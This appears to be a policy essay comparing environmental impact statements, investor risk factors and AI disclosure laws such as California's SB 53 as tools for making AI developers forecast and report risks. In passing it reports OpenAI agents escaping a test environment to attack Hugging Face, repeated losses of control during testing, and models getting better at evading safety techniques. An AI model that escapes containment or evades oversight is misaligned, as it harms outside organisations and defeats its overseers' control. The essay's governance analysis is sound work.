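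A year later, redactions had become a larger obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot judge the hidden evidence for themselves. This is a serious loss because METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

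A company can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. Anthropic did not ask METR to judge any redactions in the February report's section on automated research, but that section relied substantially on unpublished tests and surveys. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included them. Companies that ask reviewers to judge redactions should also ask them whether the report omits evidence it should include.

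The Digital Services Act lets platforms remove confidential information and details that would create security weaknesses from their published reports, but they must send the complete reports to the authorities and explain the removals. A developer could also set an expiry date for its redactions. Training methods lose much of their commercial value once rivals have caught up, so the company could promise to restore those passages after two years or explain why they were still sensitive. Forecasts need less secrecy, because publishing a 20 per cent chance of more than five confirmed attempts to disable monitoring does not show an attacker how to disable it.

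Stricter rules could make companies less candid. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the August report disclosed that those filters had been off for eleven months. A company that expected to have to publish every internal finding might investigate less or write less down. That is a reason to let reviewers talk to staff and inspect records instead of relying on what the company chooses to report.

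### Reviewers who depend on the company

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

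METR's published criticism of the February report shows that METR can disagree with Anthropic, but Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic also had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR based solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic redacted neither review. Outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer softens its criticism because it fears a veto or because it wants to be invited back.

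The terms improved in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The arrangement remains voluntary, so Gyges's objection about revocable authority still applies.

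Money may make evaluators more dependent on a developer than friendship does. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture has the staff that METR lacks, but it also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled way to fund independent evaluation exists.

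An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better way to choose and pay outside reviewers. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

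The researchers changed several rules together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Smokestack emissions are also easier to remeasure than the chance that a model will sabotage research. But AI developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the reviewers and ask a second team to repeat part of the work. There are very few reviewers to assign at random now, so the fund would first have to train more.

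### Comment on a standing list of forecasts

The best argument against copying NEPA's procedure for every model is that it would take too long. METR officially began its review of the February report on 6 March 2026 and published the review on 8 May, nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply. A 45-day comment period followed by written replies would often end after the next model had appeared. It could also delay a release that fixed a dangerous fault.

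Forecasts of harm to society need not change with every model. A developer could keep a public list of perhaps 30 forecasts, on subjects such as emotional reliance, fraud and jobs, and invite comments on the whole list twice a year. It would group the comments by argument and, within a month, publish a reply to each argument and any changes to the forecasts. When it released a model between comment periods, it would publish a page showing which forecasts the model had changed. If the estimated chance of passing the threshold for emotional reliance rose from 15 to 25 per cent, readers would know on the day of release and could challenge the new figure in the next comment period.

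Some changes should be reviewed promptly. A developer could commit in advance to an outside review before releasing any new model that doubles the developer's estimate of a catastrophic risk. It could release an urgent security fix first and start the review the same day.

Commenters could also submit their own probabilities. If a teachers' union put the chance of some harm at 40 per cent and the company put it at 10, the union would have to give its reasons, and the resolver could later score both estimates. A good forecasting record would be a reason to read the union's next comment closely, but the company would still have to answer a sound objection from someone with no record. To prevent abuse when comments are grouped, an outside body could read a random sample of those the company dismissed as repetitive or empty.

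A standing list of forecasts could become as narrow as a legal definition of catastrophe if the developer alone decided what went on it. Anyone should be able to propose a new forecast, and the developer should have to add it or publish its reason for refusing, as agencies did when they dropped an issue during scoping.

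## Lawsuits over impact statements and enforcement of AI disclosure laws

An agency that omits an important effect from an impact statement, or ignores a serious comment on it, risks a lawsuit. NEPA gives nobody a right to sue, so opponents of a project rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets federal courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. Judges ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental consequences, not whether its predictions were right, which usually isn't known until after the case ends.

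### What judges check

In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to predict how much radioactive material would escape from nuclear waste after burial, and it told its licensing boards to assume that none would. An appeals court rejected this assumption, but the Supreme Court unanimously reinstated it in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and explained its reasoning, and the justices held that courts should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from its power stations, so the prediction has not been tested.

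Agencies are more likely to lose in court if they leave an objection unanswered. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers should have written a full impact statement before letting the Dakota Access oil pipeline cross beneath a reservoir used by the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. The tribe's experts had questioned, among other things, whether the operator could detect slow leaks, and the Corps had not resolved their criticisms. The judges did not estimate the chance of a leak themselves.

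Courts generally consider only the evidence that the agency had when it decided. If a new bridge attracts twice as much traffic as forecast, residents cannot have the approval overturned for that reason. They can argue that the agency should supplement its statement, but the duty to supplement ends once the agency has no decisions left to make about the project.

These rules give an agency's lawyers a reason to care more about completeness than accuracy. Suppose one draft forecasts that a road will reduce a frog population by 30 to 50 per cent but never mentions bats, while another lists 200 species, including bats, that the road "may affect". The first draft is more useful to anyone choosing the route, but a judge who knows no biology can see that it omits bats. The second draft includes them, and no later count of frogs could contradict "may affect".

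Courts sometimes reject vague impact statements. In a 1998 Idaho logging case, an appeals court held that general statements about "possible" effects and "some risk" do not count as a "hard look" unless the agency justifies not being more definite. OpenAI's warning about GPT-4 and jobs would probably fail that test. But an agency can pass it by explaining why better information is unavailable, so the test does not guarantee a forecast that can be checked against what happens.

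### How often opponents sue and who wins

Lawsuits are rare or common depending on which decisions researchers count. John Ruple and Kayla Race, who reviewed 1,499 court opinions from 2001 to 2013, estimated that opponents challenged about one in 450 NEPA decisions. Most of those decisions were categorical exclusions, such as approvals of routine maintenance, which few people would contest. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University studied 355 large energy and transport projects for which agencies completed full impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28 per cent of them in court, and 89 per cent of those suits included a NEPA claim, so about one project in four faced such a claim. Almost two-thirds of the solar farms faced a lawsuit of some kind.

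Plaintiffs file few NEPA suits. The Government Accountability Office reported 94 in 2011, down from an average of 129 a year between 2001 and 2008.

Agencies usually win lawsuits over their impact statements. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied 387 cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 per cent. On average, 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental document and the end of the appeal. That figure overstates the length of the lawsuits because it includes the time before anyone sued and leaves out shorter cases that ended in a lower court.

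The statements also became long and slow to produce. The 1978 regulations called for final statements to normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for an unusually complex project. The Council on Environmental Quality found that statements from the mid-2010s averaged more than 650 pages without their appendices. Agencies took an average of four and a half years from the notice that opened the process to the final decision.

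### Whether lawsuits cause the padding

Critics of NEPA litigation argue that agencies cover everything in their impact statements because they cannot know which omission a plaintiff will find. A developer may lose years to a lawsuit that the agency eventually wins, and a lender may refuse to finance a wind farm until the case is over, even if no judge has stopped construction. These critics see the agencies' 80 per cent success rate as evidence of waste, since it suggests to them that most challenges delay projects without exposing a serious fault.

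Defenders can use the same figure to argue that the threat of a lawsuit makes agencies careful. They can also point to the Atomic Energy Commission, which told its hearing boards in December 1970, before courts enforced the law, that they did not have to consider environmental questions unless someone raised them. An appeals court ruled in *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) that this made "a mockery" of NEPA, and the Commission had to rewrite its procedures, a change no other body had the power to force.

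Neither side has shown how long statements would be if nobody could sue. Ruple and his co-authors Jamie Pleune and Erik Heiny later examined about 41,000 Forest Service decisions and traced much of the delay to staff shortages, unstable budgets and slow answers from permit applicants. This is good evidence that litigation is not the main cause of delay for ordinary decisions, but weaker evidence about the few large projects that opponents often take to court, where agency lawyers have the strongest reason to add pages. Both views are plausible, because the threat of a suit could make agencies write statements at all and also make the most contested ones longer than their readers need.

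### Seven County and the retreat of the courts

The Supreme Court largely sided with the critics in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved a line to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups argued that the Board had said too little in its 3,600-page impact statement about the extra drilling that the railway would encourage in the basin and the pollution from refining the oil on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court agreed in 2023 and overturned the approval.

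All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail to include and how far to trace effects, as long as their choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He blamed intrusive judges for making agencies fear litigation and write ever longer statements. He added that a flawed statement does not necessarily justify overturning an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after a better analysis.

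The majority also held that an agency does not have to assess the effects of a separate project, even one that its own decision will foreseeably encourage. Oil wells and refineries were separate from the railway, and the Board did not regulate them. The Board might still have to consider distant effects of the railway itself, such as harm to fish many miles downstream if construction polluted a river. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues followed the earlier ruling about Mexican lorries and reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of the oil it would carry.

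Lower courts soon applied the decision. In August 2025 the appeals court in Washington, DC upheld federal approval of about 1,000 feet of gas pipeline at the Mexican border, although the regulator had not fully assessed the 157-mile Texas pipeline that would feed it. An agency can still lose under the new deference if it doesn't follow its own reasoning. In June 2025 another appeals court mostly upheld the impact statement for Willow, a large oil project in Alaska, but found that the Bureau of Land Management had used a standard to rule out smaller versions of the project, then approved a version without explaining whether it met that standard. The judges sent the decision back for an explanation and left the approval in place.

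If legislators applied the majority's rule to AI, a developer could argue that every product another company builds on its model is a separate project. The developer could then leave a harmful tutoring app out of its assessment, and the app's maker may be too small for the law to require it to write one.

Congress had already tried to shorten impact statements directly. In 2023 it limited them to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, but citations and appendices don't count towards the limit. An agency worried about a lawsuit can therefore move its material on 200 species to an appendix. The limit helps readers by shortening the main text, but it doesn't change what a cautious lawyer wants on file.

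The Council withdrew its regulations in 2025, which removed the common standard by which courts had judged every agency. The Department of the Interior moved most of its procedures from regulations into a handbook, which it can change more easily and which plaintiffs will find harder to enforce. Federal agencies now largely write the rules for their own assessments, as AI developers do under SB 53.

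### Who enforces the AI laws

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and uses outside evaluators, but the developer decides what to promise on each. The developer can later weaken a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

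The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk and whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company that honestly estimates a risk at 2 per cent, on reasonable evidence, therefore does not break this rule even if the harm occurs. Securities law determines whether investors could still sue over the forecast.

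Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Enforcement also requires people who can understand the documents. According to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" as his office prepared to enforce the state's new AI laws.

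New York also relies on its attorney general but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In Illinois, an outside auditor will have a duty to look for broken promises each year, rather than leaving this to journalists and campaigners. The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company cannot escape that duty by promising less.

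### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own policies. The February 2026 accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy at the time, required extra safeguards for such a model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A lawyer for Encode, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

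In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet SB 53 and the European Code. In September, the Midas Project alleged that the company had since violated SB 53 three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no risk tier in any of the framework's four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

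OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity, "critical". It said the newer framework explains how its practices align with particular laws. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. That omission was conspicuous because OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

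The framework's wording is looser than the accusation suggests. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", sets no tiers for manipulation, and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" at launch but does not say that these will include the tier. OpenAI could argue that it kept this promise for Astra, because it reports in its safety overview of the model that Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in tests of web browsing and office work. Those results are evidence about loss of control even without a tier.

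The Midas Project has a better argument under SB 53 itself, which requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it made under its framework and their results. OpenAI's framework commits the company to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before it accepts the remaining risk. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control, that looks like a result that belongs in the summary. If it did not, it needs to explain why assigning one was impracticable. Secrecy would be a weak excuse for omitting the tier, because SB 53 requires companies to describe and justify their redactions. A court might still accept the published test results as a sufficient summary, since the act does not define what a sufficient summary is.

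### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta's office was already investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the office served a subpoena at the end of September, a day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. California sued on 16 November.

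The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it closely monitored its models in secure environments while ignoring or missing signs that they were escaping. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give investigators details of every incident. According to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, a compliance company's blog post, OpenAI responds that it published technical reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and it objects to being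 singled out.

According to the same post, the penalty sought is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Matching one maximum penalty under SB 53 would take 400 violations, but courts can count many more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. A developer can therefore face larger penalties under general consumer law than under SB 53. Consumer law also covers conduct that the developer never mentioned in a framework.

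Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, but some have sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires them to show that they lost money or property. On 12 November four organisations asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the organisations want to halt further development. Their case relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. For example, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly".

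Company lawyers will notice that the plaintiffs quote Amodei's striking number, but the plaintiffs also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on cyberattacks, biological risks and the need to keep human control over superintelligence. Those quotations contain no probability, and that did not keep Meta out of the case. Bonta's complaint likewise uses nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A developer would have to stop warning the public to avoid this use of its words, and silence about a known danger also carries legal risks.

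### Why it is safest to promise little

Plaintiffs who sue under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) look for omissions in impact statements, so agencies write too much. Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General can look for promises that AI developers have broken, which gives developers a reason to write too little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies may choose their own rules and that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

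Suppose a large developer makes 40 precise commitments, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a breach that the state can prove in a given year. The developer would average two such breaches a year, with penalties totalling up to $2 million. That sum matters little to a company of its size, but a public finding that it broke a safety law could drive customers away. A rival that says only that it "may" consult outside experts "where appropriate" runs little risk of such a finding, because it will almost never breach its commitments.

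OpenAI's framework contains several phrases of this kind. It says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which does not require it to consult anyone. It also says the document meets "baseline legal requirements" and leaves practices that go beyond the law to the Preparedness Framework. Fear of penalties may not be the reason for this caution, because tests for loss of control are immature and a company may sincerely not know what it can promise. But a lawyer who wanted to minimise liability would recommend the same structure, with a modest framework for the regulator and a more ambitious one that the company follows by choice. The ban on misleading statements limits this strategy, since it also applies to a developer's public claims about following the ambitious policy.

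After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by amending it to "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had earlier opposed the act (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A legal minimum for all developers would serve OpenAI's interests in one respect, because rivals could no longer reduce their legal risk by promising less.

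### Requiring minimum content

Legislators could weaken the incentive to promise little by listing what every transparency report must contain. For each catastrophic risk named in the act, a developer might have to state the current tier, the probability of reaching the next one within a year, and the main evidence for both. If it could not estimate one of these, it would have to say so and explain why. Such a rule would have made the dispute over the missing tiers easy to settle, because anyone could have seen that the required entry for loss of control was blank, whatever OpenAI had promised in its framework.

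The European Code already requires some of this content. Drafters can start from METR's (2025) model framework, in which METR has marked what comes from SB 53 and what is best practice or an example of how to meet the Code. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Without that capacity, officials could confirm that a developer had filled in a form but not that it had answered honestly.

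NEPA's record suggests keeping the list of required disclosures short. A developer will write 400 pages to protect itself if a court has to decide whether it discussed loss of control thoroughly enough, but extra pages offer no protection if the court only checks that a probability and a date are present. Legislators would have to revise a fixed list as new dangers appear, and companies could still enter dishonest numbers. Scoring the estimates against outcomes would later expose some of those numbers, but not the ones for rare catastrophes.

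The penalty for leaving an entry blank also has to exceed the cost of filling it in honestly. If a developer thinks that publishing a 10 per cent estimate will lose it $5 million in sales, a $1 million fine will not persuade it to publish. A fine set as a share of revenue, or a rule against releasing the model until the entry is complete, might. But punishing a company because its honest estimate proved wrong would bring back the incentive to say nothing.

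Outsiders could help enforce a short list without the expense of a typical NEPA case. The law could let any resident notify a developer of a missing entry and, after 30 days, ask a court to order its publication. The court would not award damages or review the developer's reasoning. Under such a law, the Midas Project could have sent notice about the GPT-5.6 preview in June and gone to court before OpenAI released Astra in September.

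## Risk disclosures to investors and protection for honest forecasts

A company that sells shares to the US public must give buyers a prospectus, a document that includes warnings about what could go wrong. These warnings are called risk factors, and since December 2005 most listed companies have also had to include them in their annual reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asks for the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so a harm to society belongs among the risk factors only if it could also affect the value of the shares.

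### Why risk factors turn into boilerplate

Like agencies writing impact statements, companies pad their risk factors because an extra paragraph takes almost no effort, while an omission can lead to a lawsuit. Fear of lawsuits also encourages vague wording, because a company that warns only of earthquakes in California is less well protected if one strikes its offices in Oregon. Precise warnings can also help competitors, for example by revealing which customer the company depends on most.

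The SEC discourages generic warnings. Since 2020, a company with more than 15 pages of risk factors has had to add a short summary and move risks that could apply to every company to the end. These rules make the text easier to navigate but give lawyers little reason to cut it. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

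### What studies of risk factors have found

John Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted risk-related words in annual reports from the first years of the 2005 rule. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced, such as heavy debt or lawsuits. Investors' assessments of the companies' risk and value reflected what the companies wrote, so even imperfect disclosures were informative.

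Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how specific companies' risk factors were. Their software counted names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the length of the risk-factor section. "We depend on a few large customers" would score zero, while "Walmart provided 28 per cent of our sales in 2010" would score well. When companies published more specific risk factors, share prices moved more and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risk. However, the measure counts any number or name, including the date of a past lawsuit, so a company can score highly without forecasting anything.

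Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the median length of annual reports rose from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for almost all the growth. The reports also became less specific, with more boilerplate and repetition. This is compatible with the 2014 result, because risky companies can write more than safe ones even while every company's report gets longer and vaguer.

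Readers may also miss useful information in a long document. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared each company's report with its previous one. An investor who bought shares in companies that had kept their wording, and bet against those that had changed it, could have earned up to 1.88 per cent a month above what standard models predict, before trading costs. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Share prices hardly moved when the reports appeared, which suggests that few investors compared them with the previous ones. AI developers could make this comparison easier by marking every change from their previous report.

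Fear of lawsuits can improve disclosures as well as pad them. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2016) found that, before the 2005 rule made disclosure compulsory, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more risks, updated them more often and described them in more readable language. Other companies caught up after the rule. Any protection for AI developers from lawsuits over their forecasts should therefore preserve the incentive to disclose risks well.

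### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its first public prospectus on 26 October 2026. The risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, according to a count in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They filled 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

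The table lists seven warnings about society from the October filing. The wording comes from the articles by Mills and Ortutay, ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

| Harm | What Anthropic wrote about the future | What it reported as having happened |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or extinction | "Concerns have been raised" that advanced AI could pose these risks | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns |
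| AI acting on its own | "There is a risk" of harmful actions "independently and at scale" | Four of its models entered other organisations' systems during tests |
| Weapons | Future models should have abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to attackers | Its most capable models have shown such abilities |
| Cyberattacks | People could misuse its models for malware and attacks on infrastructure | Attackers have used AI in "high-profile cyberattacks" |
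| Weaker oversight | Its ability to measure whether models are aligned "may decline" | Models have become better at evading some safety techniques |
| Inequality | AI "has the potential to concentrate power and wealth" | Nothing in the quoted passage |
| Data centres | New rules or charges could follow from disputes over land, water and power | Data centres have caused public controversy |

None of the seven warnings includes a probability, a date or a number of people who might be harmed. The only figure in them, four models, concerns the past. The rest of the 69,800-word section could contain exceptions, but journalists found these warnings the most striking. Anthropic was more exact about its own costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) mentions a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover.

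The sentence about extinction is especially hard to contradict because it reports that people have raised concerns, which would be true even if the danger were zero. Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", but Mowshowitz (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. Both have a point, since few companies tell investors that their industry might end humanity, but Anthropic does not say how likely it thinks this is.

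People at Anthropic have been more precise elsewhere. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher put it above 10 per cent within ten years. Ortutay notes that Amodei warned in September that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the internet within six to twelve months. A company can reasonably decline to adopt an employee's guess, or even its chief executive's, as an official estimate. But Anthropic could have told investors that such estimates existed and that it had none of its own.

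The State of AI, a website, argues that risk factors deserve more weight than speeches because companies are liable for what they disclose in risk factors. That liability is a good reason to trust reports of past incidents but a weaker reason to trust warnings about the future, because investors seldom sue a company for warning them too much.

Anthropic's shares sold above the estimated price despite the warnings. Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and on 18 November it announced a price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Investors may have ignored the risk factors, or they may have already known about the dangers and thought the investment was worth the risk.

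### When a company calls a past event a future risk

Risk factors can mislead investors if a company describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue over that omission, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

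Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its business, though it had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. The same appeals court ruled in 2023 that investors could sue, even though Facebook did not yet know whether the episode would harm its business. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Courts elsewhere have been more lenient. One held in 2015 that a reasonable investor would not treat risk factors as a history of past problems, because they concern the future.

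Anthropic seems to have drafted its prospectus with these cases in mind. According to ABC News, the company wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It thus told investors that circumvention had already happened. This kind of liability works well because it concerns facts that the company already has and a court can verify. The company does not have to predict how often its safeguards will fail next year.

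### Costs to shareholders and to everyone else

According to Ortutay, Anthropic repeatedly describes harms as events that "could adversely affect our business". Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, criticises this approach in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He writes that the filing covers job displacement, rogue agents and catastrophe as risks to Anthropic but does not account for the harm its products could do to other people. He found one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise.

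Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a Public Risk Statement. It would describe, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He would draw topics from a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with Oxfam. The register includes the cases of an algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands for fraud and a doctor in Poland whose skills declined.

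The obvious reply is that a prospectus serves a different purpose. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist whom Ortutay interviewed, praises risk factors for helping people decide whether to invest. Harm to others may not matter for that decision, and it can even make the shares more valuable. If a translation agency replaces 50 translators with Claude, the translators lose their income and Anthropic gains a customer. An investor needs to know about the lost jobs only if they might lead to a new tax, a boycott or a lawsuit. Chakravorti's proposal is compatible with this reply because he wants a separate document.

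His examples are less convincing as evidence of what Anthropic omitted, because they involve other organisations' systems, but they do show that some societal harms can be measured. Before their clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors in the Polish study found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But a developer of medical AI could forecast the same measure for its own customers.

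Anthropic already has a legal reason to report on the interests of people other than shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) acknowledges a duty to balance investors' financial interests with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report on those interests at least every two years, including facts about their success in promoting them. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort, not results. The law requires the company to send the report only to shareholders. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balancing duty, so a translator who lost her job could not sue on that basis.

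The European Union's sustainability reporting rules take a broader approach. Large companies must report both how social and environmental problems affect them and how their business affects people and the environment. The EU limited the rules to far fewer companies after complaints about the cost. A Public Risk Statement would be cheaper if it contained a few forecasts instead of another long list of topics.

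### What the US safe harbour protects

Congress created a safe harbour for companies' forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. It protects a forward-looking statement from private investors' lawsuits in either of two main situations:

- the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result;
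- the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading.

Generic warnings are not enough for the first route. In 2004 an appeals court let a lawsuit by investors against Baxter, a medical-products company, go ahead because the company's warnings might have omitted the main risks it faced when it made its forecast. But several courts treat the two routes as alternatives, so in those courts a company can escape liability for a forecast it knew was false if its warnings were good enough.

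The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so it did not protect Anthropic's prospectus. The Securities Act also makes a company liable for material false statements in its registration documents, even if it did not intend to mislead. However, the Supreme Court gave honest estimates some protection in *Omnicare* (2015). An opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, but it can be misleading if the speaker does not believe it or omits important facts about its basis. A prospectus could therefore have included an honest 5 per cent estimate of some harm, but the company would have risked liability if it had not told investors that its own specialists put the chance at 30 per cent.

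Now that Anthropic is listed, the 1995 safe harbour can cover forecasts in its later reports. But the act defines forward-looking statements mainly as financial projections, business plans and expectations of economic performance, so a forecast of how many users will become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may not qualify. The SEC could add such forecasts by rule, but this would protect a developer only from lawsuits by investors, not from those by an injured user or a state attorney general.

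Safe harbours seem to encourage forecasts. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied 523 technology and pharmaceutical companies and found that the companies issued more earnings and sales forecasts after the 1995 act, without a clear loss of accuracy.

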